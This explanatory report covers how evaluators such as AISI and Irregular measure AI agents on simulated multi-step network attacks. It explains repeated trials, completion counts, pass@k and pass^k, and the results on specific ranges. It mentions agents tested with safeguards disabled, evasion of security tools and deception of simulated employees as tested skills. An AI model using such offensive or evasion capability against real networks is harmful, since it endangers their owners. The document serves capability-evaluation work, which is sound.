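# How Reliably AI Agents Complete Multi-Step Cyberattack Tests: Partial Completion, Full Completion and Variation Across Repeated Trials

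## What a repeated trial of a cyber agent measures

Evaluations of AI cyber capability test how well an AI system can attack computer networks. Government institutes and AI companies run them on simulated machines, and developers, researchers and policymakers use the results to track progress and judge risk. Early tests were mostly written questions, while the newest are whole simulated attacks that would take a human professional days. AI systems do not behave the same way every time, so evaluators repeat a test and then have to summarise differing results.

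In a test reported in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed the attack three times and got through 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Reported alone, the completion rate and the average number of steps would give readers quite different pictures of the same ten attempts.

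### One run, from instruction to score

A language model is a program that continues text by producing tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Because it can only produce tokens, it needs a second program to act on anything. This agent software (also "scaffold" or "harness") gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and the two together make an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model receives the goal and the history so far and writes output. The software turns that output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software adds the observation to the history for the next round.

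An agent's score measures the model and its scaffold (the software that runs the model) together, even when the score is reported under the model's name alone. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran one coding model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 programming tasks in two different scaffolds. It solved about 64% of the tasks in one and 35% in the other.

The simpler kind of cyber test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle. As Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a vulnerable server holds a hidden string, the flag, and the agent passes if it returns that string. A computer can grade this by matching text, but the grade is all-or-nothing, so an agent that fails at the last obstacle scores the same as one that never got started. Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by reading the logs or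 by dividing the task into checkpoints in advance.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out an attack with many linked steps. In the CTFs that Ghanem describes, the network is at most a handful of machines that can all connect to one another. A range has separate zones and false leads, and the agent may have to backtrack or apply what it learned in one part of the network to another. The Last Ones, the AISI range in the April example, runs from initial reconnaissance to takeover of a whole company network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

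A run, or trial, is one complete attempt from a fresh start. The agent begins with a foothold inside the network and an instruction that states the goal. The model writes a command, the agent software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. After enough rounds, the history becomes too long for the model to take in at once. AISI has therefore used a compaction tool, described in its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that lets the model keep track of more of its history in the same space.

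The run stops when the agent reaches the final goal or uses up its budget. In April, AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens. Other evaluators limit turns, hours or money. Some runs would fail even with a larger budget because the agent has made a mistake it cannot undo, is following an approach that won't work, or has reached a problem the model cannot solve. A single run is fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators repeat runs across many tasks and models. AISI's April averages are based on five to fifteen runs per model.

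Each run then shows whether the agent reached the final goal (full completion) and how many steps it achieved (partial completion). The steps are intermediate goals into which the evaluators divided the range. Evaluators usually report partial completion as a mean across runs.

That mean can overstate an agent's progress because the steps are not equal units of work. The UK and US testing agencies caution that later checkpoints on The Last Ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as reported in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An agent that has passed 22 of 32 steps has therefore probably done less than 22/32 of the work. Full completion is evidence only about small and weakly defended networks, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize actions that would set off an alarm.

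### Why two runs of the same agent differ

The most direct cause of variation between trials is sampling. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the text-generation software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example of a customer-service agent with four possible next actions, at probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. If the software always chose the most likely action, the agent would look up the customer's order every time. With sampling, it will do something else in roughly 36 cases out of 100.

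Evaluators can switch sampling off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token, but runs still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and eight another. They differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. When the company's researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

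Variation also comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list files and databases that change, clocks, failed connections and timeouts as sources. On a simulated network, a machine might answer a probe in the first run and time out in the second. An agent that concludes from the timeout that no machine uses that address will look elsewhere.

Evaluators must also eliminate differences in the starting environment between runs. If the first run alters a machine and nobody restores it, the second run faces a different task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the usual repeated-trial statistics apply only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones.

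Small differences grow because everything an agent does becomes part of what it reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they typically split within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, at temperature zero, the model's private reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place to make the repair and succeeded.

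Repeated runs may follow the same overall approach but differ in the details. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, recorded 1,140 runs on 19 office-style tasks, such as scheduling and data retrieval. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average agreement of 0.87, but differed more in the specific values they gave those tools, where agreement was 0.69. On longer and more open tasks, the overall approach can change too. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports three runs of one programming task that took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

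### Five runs, four numbers

The table below is invented. It shows one agent's results in five runs of a ten-step task.

| Run | Steps achieved (of 10) | Full completion? | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | No | Followed a path that led nowhere |
| 2 | 10 | Yes | Reached the goal |
| 3 | 9 | No | Budget ran out |
| 4 | 7 | No | Early mistake it never undid |
| 5 | 9 | No | Budget ran out |

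The mean of 8.6 steps out of 10 shows how far runs get, especially the failed ones, though averaging the failures alone (8.25 here) shows their progress more clearly. The mean does not show how often the agent finishes. It would also be 8.6 if the five runs completed 8, 9, 9, 9 and 8 steps, with no successes, or if four runs completed every step and one stalled at step 3.

Pass@1 is the probability that the agent finishes the test in a single run. Evaluators estimate it as the share of runs in which the agent finished, here one in five, or 20%.

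A separate measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it shows whether the agent can finish at all. One of the five runs reached the goal, so success is possible. If the true chance per run is 20%, five fresh runs would include at least one success about 67% of the time, and ten fresh runs about 89% of the time. Because the value depends on k, a pass@k figure means very little unless k is stated.

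The last measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k runs succeed. At the same 20% success rate per run, the agent would succeed five times in a row in about one of every 3,000 sets of five runs, so nobody could rely on it to finish the task on demand.

Researchers first used pass@k for programs that write code, where automatic tests can pick out one working answer among many bad ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to get it right for every customer. Averaged over 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try, but only about 25% of the time when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, eight straight successes would have happened only about 2% of the time, so the agent must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

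*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats pass@3 as capability, pass@1 as the expected performance of one run and pass^3 as reliability. It reports that scores fall two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. "Capability" slightly overstates what pass@k measures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k more narrowly, as a sign of solutions that the agent can produce but does not produce consistently. The gap describes the current agent, not what further training might achieve. The same paper warns that zero successes in a sample do not establish a true probability of zero, which matters a good deal when the sample is five runs.

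The right measure for a cyberattack depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If an attacker can try again unnoticed, only one attempt has to succeed, so pass@k is appropriate. Pass@1 fits better when a clumsy first attempt would alert the defenders. Tests on ranges without defenders cannot show which situation an attacker would be in.

### Variation among runs and differences between models

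All of the variation so far comes from one agent repeating one task. Evaluators can identify a difference between models only by comparing it with this variation. Suppose a second, weaker agent attempts the invented task once and completes eight steps. It looks better than the first agent when compared with run 4 of the table, but worse when compared with run 2.

Sometimes results differ far more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports results for Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run that AISI counted as completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Because each model had the same outcome across these runs, chance variation between runs explains little of the difference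 between models.

The April results are less clear-cut. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A single run of each might have ranked them differently, depending on how much each model's results varied between runs. Averages don't show that variation, so AISI also plotted the lowest and highest run at each token budget.

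## Repeated runs on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI began its range experiments with two simulated networks, in each of which the designers had planted a route to the goal. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that operates machinery. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on both ranges, and none of them finished either one.

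The weaknesses in these ranges form a chain that starts inside the network. An agent usually needs something it obtained earlier, such as access to another machine, to attempt the next step. An agent that gets stuck therefore tends to stop scoring, and the number of steps it completed shows roughly where in the chain it stopped.

### Three completions on The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A run that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developer's advertised prices, so ten such runs cost about $850.

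Claude Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model in April, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

If each of the three completed runs counts for all 32 steps, together they account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps achieved across the ten runs. The seven failed runs account for the other 124, or about 18 each. The average of 22 therefore falls between the typical failed run and the completed runs, and perhaps no single run ended near it.

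Excluding the three runs that completed the chain reduces Mythos Preview's average lead over Opus 4.6 from six steps to about two. This comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview, because it drops that model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was that it sometimes got through the last part of the chain, which Opus 4.6 never did.

The averages and AISI's chart of the lowest and highest runs are not enough to determine whether the seven failed runs all stopped at one hard obstacle near step 18, or whether some stopped early and others close to the goal. A single obstacle would suggest that the agent lacks a particular skill, while scattered end points would suggest ordinary mistakes that could happen at any step.

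Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million tokens, so at least some of its runs must have been making progress late in their budgets. A larger budget might have turned a few failures into completions.

### Unequal numbers of runs

The averages in the April report rest on different numbers of runs. For several models, the number falls once a run passes 10 million tokens:

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
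|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

AISI marked the 10-million-token point on its chart with a dashed line. For Opus 4.5, the curve averages 15 runs to the left of the line and five to the right. If those five runs happened to be better or worse than the rest, the curve would bend at the line even though the agent had not changed.

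The shaded band between the lowest and highest run has a similar problem. Fifteen runs are more likely than five to include an unusually good or bad one, so the band tends to be narrower where there are fewer runs. Readers could easily mistake this narrowing at large budgets for more consistent behaviour. Only Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs over the full length, so comparisons among those three are the most reliable.

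### Two counts for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. At the end of April, AISI reported that it had done so in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as slightly behind on bug-finding ability overall, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two as level. A difference of one completion in ten runs is too small to show which description is right.

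In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a different count for GPT-5.5, three completions in ten attempts, without explaining the change. AISI might have run ten new attempts, corrected the grade of an old one, or changed the agent software. AISI says that its new Mythos Preview results come from a later version of that model, but does not say this about GPT-5.5.

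If AISI did run ten new attempts, chance alone would be enough to explain the different counts. An unchanged agent that completes a quarter of its runs in the long term would complete a different number in two separate sets of ten about four times in five.

The April and May figures can be added only if they come from separate sets of runs, in which case the total is five completions in 20. If the May figure replaces the April one, the total is three in ten, and adding the counts would include some runs twice.

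### The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and Cooling Tower

After the April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved at one point in its training). This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs.

The measured completion rate had doubled, but the average number of steps completed would have risen only from 22 to about 26 if the four failed runs got about as far as the failures in April. The average would have risen proportionally less because failed runs on The Last Ones already completed more than half of the available steps.

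The doubling could also be due to chance rather than improvement. If an unchanged agent had a 45% chance of finishing each run, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

Cooling Tower provides better evidence of a difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could not complete this range, and *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also failed to solve an industrial control simulation. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first completions by any model. AISI does not say how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made. If it made ten, each with the same 30% chance of success, it would have failed all ten only about 3% of the time.

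According to AISI, Mythos Preview had earlier got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, before its skill with industrial equipment could make a difference, so that failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In a sequential test, a failure is evidence about the step where the agent stopped but provides very little about later steps. A completion is more informative because the agent must have got through both the IT and industrial sections.

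The newer checkpoint finished the seven-step range half as often as the 32-step one. With ten runs on each, the gap could partly be luck, but it suggests that the number of steps is not a reliable measure of difficulty. Evaluators decide how finely to divide an attack, and they could split Cooling Tower into 20 smaller steps without making it any harder.

AISI concluded from the two Mythos Preview results that a large jump in capability does not always need a new model release. Completion counts therefore need to be reported with the model version. One version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten runs, and another completed the same range in six of ten.

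### Where open-weight models stalled

Over the summer, AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had ten runs each. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. An 11-step version of the same range would not have shown the difference between the two models.

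AISI cautions that the curves do not show why an agent stalls. It may lack the technical skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of information it needs over a long plan. Evaluators could test this by starting fresh runs at the step where the agent stalled. If it then passed easily, it would probably have a problem with long tasks. If it failed again, it would more likely lack the skill.

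The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one full-length run with Opus 4.6, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. Those repeated runs would be worthwhile only if the model had some chance of getting past its obstacle.

AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than its results on isolated tasks, because it has many isolated tasks and only a few ranges. Ten or even 100 runs on The Last Ones give a better estimate of a model's performance on that range, but a model that happens to suit that network will look strong however many runs it gets.

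Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK institute and the US government's AI testing centre, placed it well below the newest leading models. However, TechInformed reported that it completed a simulated network attack.

### Doing Life: similar counts for an open and a closed model

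In its April report, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* gave results for two models on three new ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June that Anthropic has since surpassed.

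The ranges are Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced and Zero Energy. Doing Life is a small company network with baseline protections. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, and the designers disabled the weaker ways of logging in. The Last Ones lacked these automatic defences.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the two models used the same agent software and standard security tools, without internet access. AISI disabled the safeguards that would normally make Mythos 5 refuse or limit help with an attack, but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it. This could have put Kimi at a disadvantage, since a refusal would have counted as a failed run even if the model had the skill to succeed, but Kimi refused none of the tasks.

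Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi completed the harder Doing Life Advanced once. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest of the three networks, according to both Data Governance Signal and AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

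AISI says the two models performed "comparably", and these counts can't support a much stronger claim. Kimi's three against two is no evidence that it is better, and ten runs each are too few to rule out a fairly large difference in either direction. The result on Zero Energy adds little, because a model that scores zero may have nearly succeeded or come nowhere close.

Completion counts can be compared directly only between runs on the same network. Kimi completed Doing Life in three of ten runs, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint also completed The Last Ones three times, but Kimi's result is stronger if Doing Life is the harder network, as AISI intended.

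Kimi breached one network in three of ten attempts. A subheading in Faisal's article, "Three of ten networks breached", wrongly implies that it faced ten different networks. The result shows that the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails against the same machines. Results from one network can't show whether the model can handle some kinds of network and not others.

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. If that is the cost of a run that succeeded, it leaves out the runs that failed. At three successes in ten, and with failures costing the same as successes, each completed attack would cost about $140. Failures may well cost more, since an agent that never reaches the goal can keep going until its budget runs out. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

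### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path by itself.

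AISI could list 32 steps for The Last Ones because it had built the path. Partial completion is harder to define on Zero Energy, which has no planted route. The evaluators could not know in advance which path an agent would take, so they would need more general milestones to measure progress.

Because Zero Energy had no planted route, failures there were also harder to interpret. When a range has a planted route, the evaluators know that a solution exists even if every agent fails. On Zero Energy, they could not be sure of this until the first completion showed that the network could be solved, at least as AISI had set it up.

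AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to an end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to AISI, the successful models applied known techniques but also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

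Each model tested on Zero Energy either succeeded in every run that reached an end (the two Astra models) or never succeeded (GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro). By contrast, models finished between two and six runs in ten on The Last Ones and Doing Life. Zero Energy may depend heavily on a single ability, such as doing original research on an unfamiliar system, and a model with this ability may be able to keep trying until something works. Alternatively, the divide may appear because AISI happened to test no model of intermediate strength. Testing one would show whether the divide comes from the range or from the choice of models.

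### The lost run and the failed model

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the fault as unrelated to the test. If so, leaving the run out is reasonable, since it contains no evidence that the agent would have failed. Counting it as a failure would give 11 of 12, or 92%, so the choice makes little difference.

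Exclusions like this can still bias a result. Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a fault, and GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted almost two days. If the runs in which a model struggles are also the longest, faults will remove more failures than successes, and the success rate among the remaining runs will be too high. Losing one run out of 12 cannot bias the result much, but losing more would. AISI avoids misleading readers by reporting the excluded run and why it ended.

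An agent that completes every run may still fail in later ones. One with an 80% success rate would complete 12 runs in a row about 7% of the time.

Thesis9 reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, without giving the number of attempts or how far each one got. Three failures would be weak evidence that the model cannot solve the range, and 12 would be considerably stronger evidence. Runs that ended close to the goal would also suggest more ability than runs that made no progress. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

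### Typical runs and the fastest run

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the differences between them were in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 40% as much.

Much of the news coverage concentrated on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Constantin put the five hours in the headline and gave the medians further down.

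Another reason the fastest run is a poor summary is that it depends on the number of runs. The fastest success in 100 runs of an agent will probably be quicker than the fastest in 12 runs of the same agent. The median does not shift systematically with the number of runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took roughly a third of its median time, and its median time was a similar fraction of GPT-6 Astra's. An evaluator with one run of each model could therefore have badly misjudged how much faster the newer one was. On this range, repeated runs were useful mainly for estimating speed and cost.

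Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

The repeated runs took few resources compared with the range. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $5,000 for GPT-6 Astra, while the range took five months to prepare. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

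### What the networks leave out

AISI ran the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The counts therefore measure what the models can do without those safeguards, rather than what a member of the public could get from the released product. OpenAI launched that product with tighter safeguards and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access.

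A misconfiguration also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended, because it gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who had already gained a foothold. The Last Ones starts from a foothold by design, so the mistake makes the two ranges more alike in this respect. The 12 of 12 result is therefore much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving through a hardened network from the inside.

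If all three OpenAI models had the same extra access, the mistake cannot explain why two succeeded and one failed. But it could affect comparisons with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. If AISI corrected the error before testing those two, they faced a harder version of the range than the Astra models did.

No human defenders watched any of these networks. Doing Life and Zero Energy have automatic protections, which can block an action but cannot investigate a suspicious pattern and shut the attacker out. An agent on Zero Energy could therefore spend 15 or 42 hours testing ideas that mostly failed. A security team that responded to the early failures might have ended many of the successful runs, but the experiments cannot be used to estimate how many.

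Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this could make an attack easier or harder. The agent has less to search, but there are also fewer services and employees that could provide a way in.

AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. Going from 3 completions in 10 runs on one range to 12 in 12 on the other is plainly a large improvement, but there is no common scale for measuring it. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to measure breaking into the network and moving around inside it separately, by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside.

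## Isolated tasks compared with full scenarios

AISI's range results could not show whether an agent that stalls lacks a skill or cannot combine the skills it has. Evaluators can investigate this by testing the same model on both isolated tasks and long scenarios. If the model passes the tasks but fails the scenarios, the problem is more likely to be combining skills than lacking one, provided the tasks cover the skills needed in the scenarios.

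The security company Irregular has tested a series of OpenAI models on both isolated tasks and full scenarios, partly in cooperation with OpenAI. AISI has done much the same with its CTFs and ranges.

### Irregular's three suites

The Atomic Challenges are tasks with a single objective, such as attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, or evading security tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the model's average success rate in each of these three areas and how many of the 22 challenges it solved at least once.

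An isolated task has a narrow goal, but an agent may need several steps to reach it. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the hard tasks of this kind require an agent to combine several vulnerabilities and work out undocumented protocols. Models scored near zero on these hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark that tests whole operations. The designers start from a real incident and set out the attacker's decisions as an attack tree, a branching diagram of what each action depends on. They then build a new, private network around the tree, so that no model can have read the solution during training. The networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and some have simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. Irregular reports the average success rate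 across attempts and the number of scenarios the model solved at least once.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real software and devices, such as databases and phones, with no planted vulnerabilities and no solutions known beforehand. The agent gets a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file, and a hidden flag proves that it succeeded. Staff predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how closely security researchers have already examined it. They sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, then check these predictions against models' actual results.

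FrontierCyber credits partial progress separately. For example, the designers might install an app with a unique name on a phone. If an agent with access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably reached information it should not be able to see, even if it never reaches the objective. Because vendors patch their systems and vulnerabilities become public, Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot (a fixed version of the suite) and at the same time.

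### Task and scenario scores for six models

The table combines figures from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4, the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol has two rows because *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives different figures for it than the earlier report.

| Model | Network tasks | Vulnerability tasks | Evasion tasks | Scenarios, average | Scenarios solved at least once |
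|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 11% | 5 of 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% | 9 of 10 |

GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about four of five attempts at isolated network and vulnerability tasks but did not complete any of the full scenarios. Irregular called this a composition gap and thought the model could use the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long run.

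The change from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 supports this explanation. Scores on isolated network and vulnerability tasks rose by only one or two points, and the evasion score fell. Yet GPT-5.4 solved five scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Something other than the isolated skills seems to have improved, but it may have been the software running the model rather than the model itself. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding program and GPT-5.4 in a setup that was designed to maximize its performance and automatically compacted its history. Software that handles a long history well would help more on scenarios than on short tasks.

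From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average score rose from 94% to 100% on isolated network tasks and from 27% to 59% on full scenarios. The larger gain on scenarios doesn't show that the ability to combine steps improved more than skill at individual tasks, because a model that already scores 94% on isolated tasks can gain at most six points there. The six-point gain is also hard to interpret because Sol's network score differs by four points between the two reports.

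The FrontierCyber challenges are much harder, and Astra solved 86 of the 226 (38%) compared with Sol's 34. Astra evidently gained skill that the Atomic Challenges were too easy to measure. However, neither model solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's Elite band. A scenario that depended on a discovery of that difficulty could stop Astra for lack of skill, even though it succeeded in every attempt at the isolated vulnerability tasks.

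The FrontierCyber difficulty bands only roughly predict which challenges models solve. Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so both did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol's earlier result of 19 out of 197 comes from a different snapshot, so the rise to 34 out of 226 is not evidence that the same model improved.

Every model in the table scored between 48% and 56% on isolated evasion tasks, while average scenario success rose from zero to 59%. Better evasion therefore cannot explain the improvement on scenarios. But weak evasion, rather than a composition gap, could explain some of the remaining failures, since the scenario networks contain monitoring tools that react to an attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* names operational security, which includes staying undetected, as a limit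 on the model's real-world capability.

### Astra's 59% average and nine solved scenarios

GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If each scenario counts equally, its average across the nine it solved was about 66%.

Very different patterns could produce these two numbers. Astra might succeed about 66% of the time on each of the nine scenarios, or every time on five of them and about 22% of the time on the other four. The chance of three successes in a row on a scenario picked at random from the ten would be about 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. Irregular published no per-scenario counts, so readers can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

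"Nine of ten" is also a pass@k figure, and Irregular does not give k, the number of attempts. Astra may be unable to solve the tenth scenario, or it may solve it so rarely that none of the attempts succeeded.

The calculation behind the 66% also allows a rough comparison with older models. In the scenarios that each model solved at least once, GPT-5.4 succeeded about 24% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 44% and GPT-6 Astra about 66%. Newer models solved a larger share of the scenarios and solved them more consistently.

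Models with similar averages on isolated tasks can also differ on individual tasks. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, whereas Irregular had earlier reported that Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all 22. Astra averaged 100% on network and vulnerability tasks, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. Its evasion average was still close to the other models' averages, so if the challenges were the same, Astra must have done better than they did on some evasion tasks and worse on others.

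GPT-5.4 scores much higher on OpenAI's own range than on CyScenarioBench, but the two tests differ in both scenarios and scoring. OpenAI runs each of its 15 scenarios 16 times and counts a scenario as passed if any run succeeds. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of them, or 73%. Its average on CyScenarioBench was 11%, which would rise to 45% if every scenario solved at least once counted as passed.

### AISI's CTF results by difficulty

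AISI sorts its CTFs into four levels by the human experience they normally require. Technical non-expert tasks, the lowest level, require a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

In the April tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models at apprentice level in 2023. AISI gave models about five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens each at the two higher levels.

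The version of Mythos Preview that scored 73% on expert CTFs finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. This fits Irregular's results, but the 73% can't be taken as the model's chance of passing each step of the range, because some steps are probably much easier than an expert CTF and others may need skills that the CTFs don't test.

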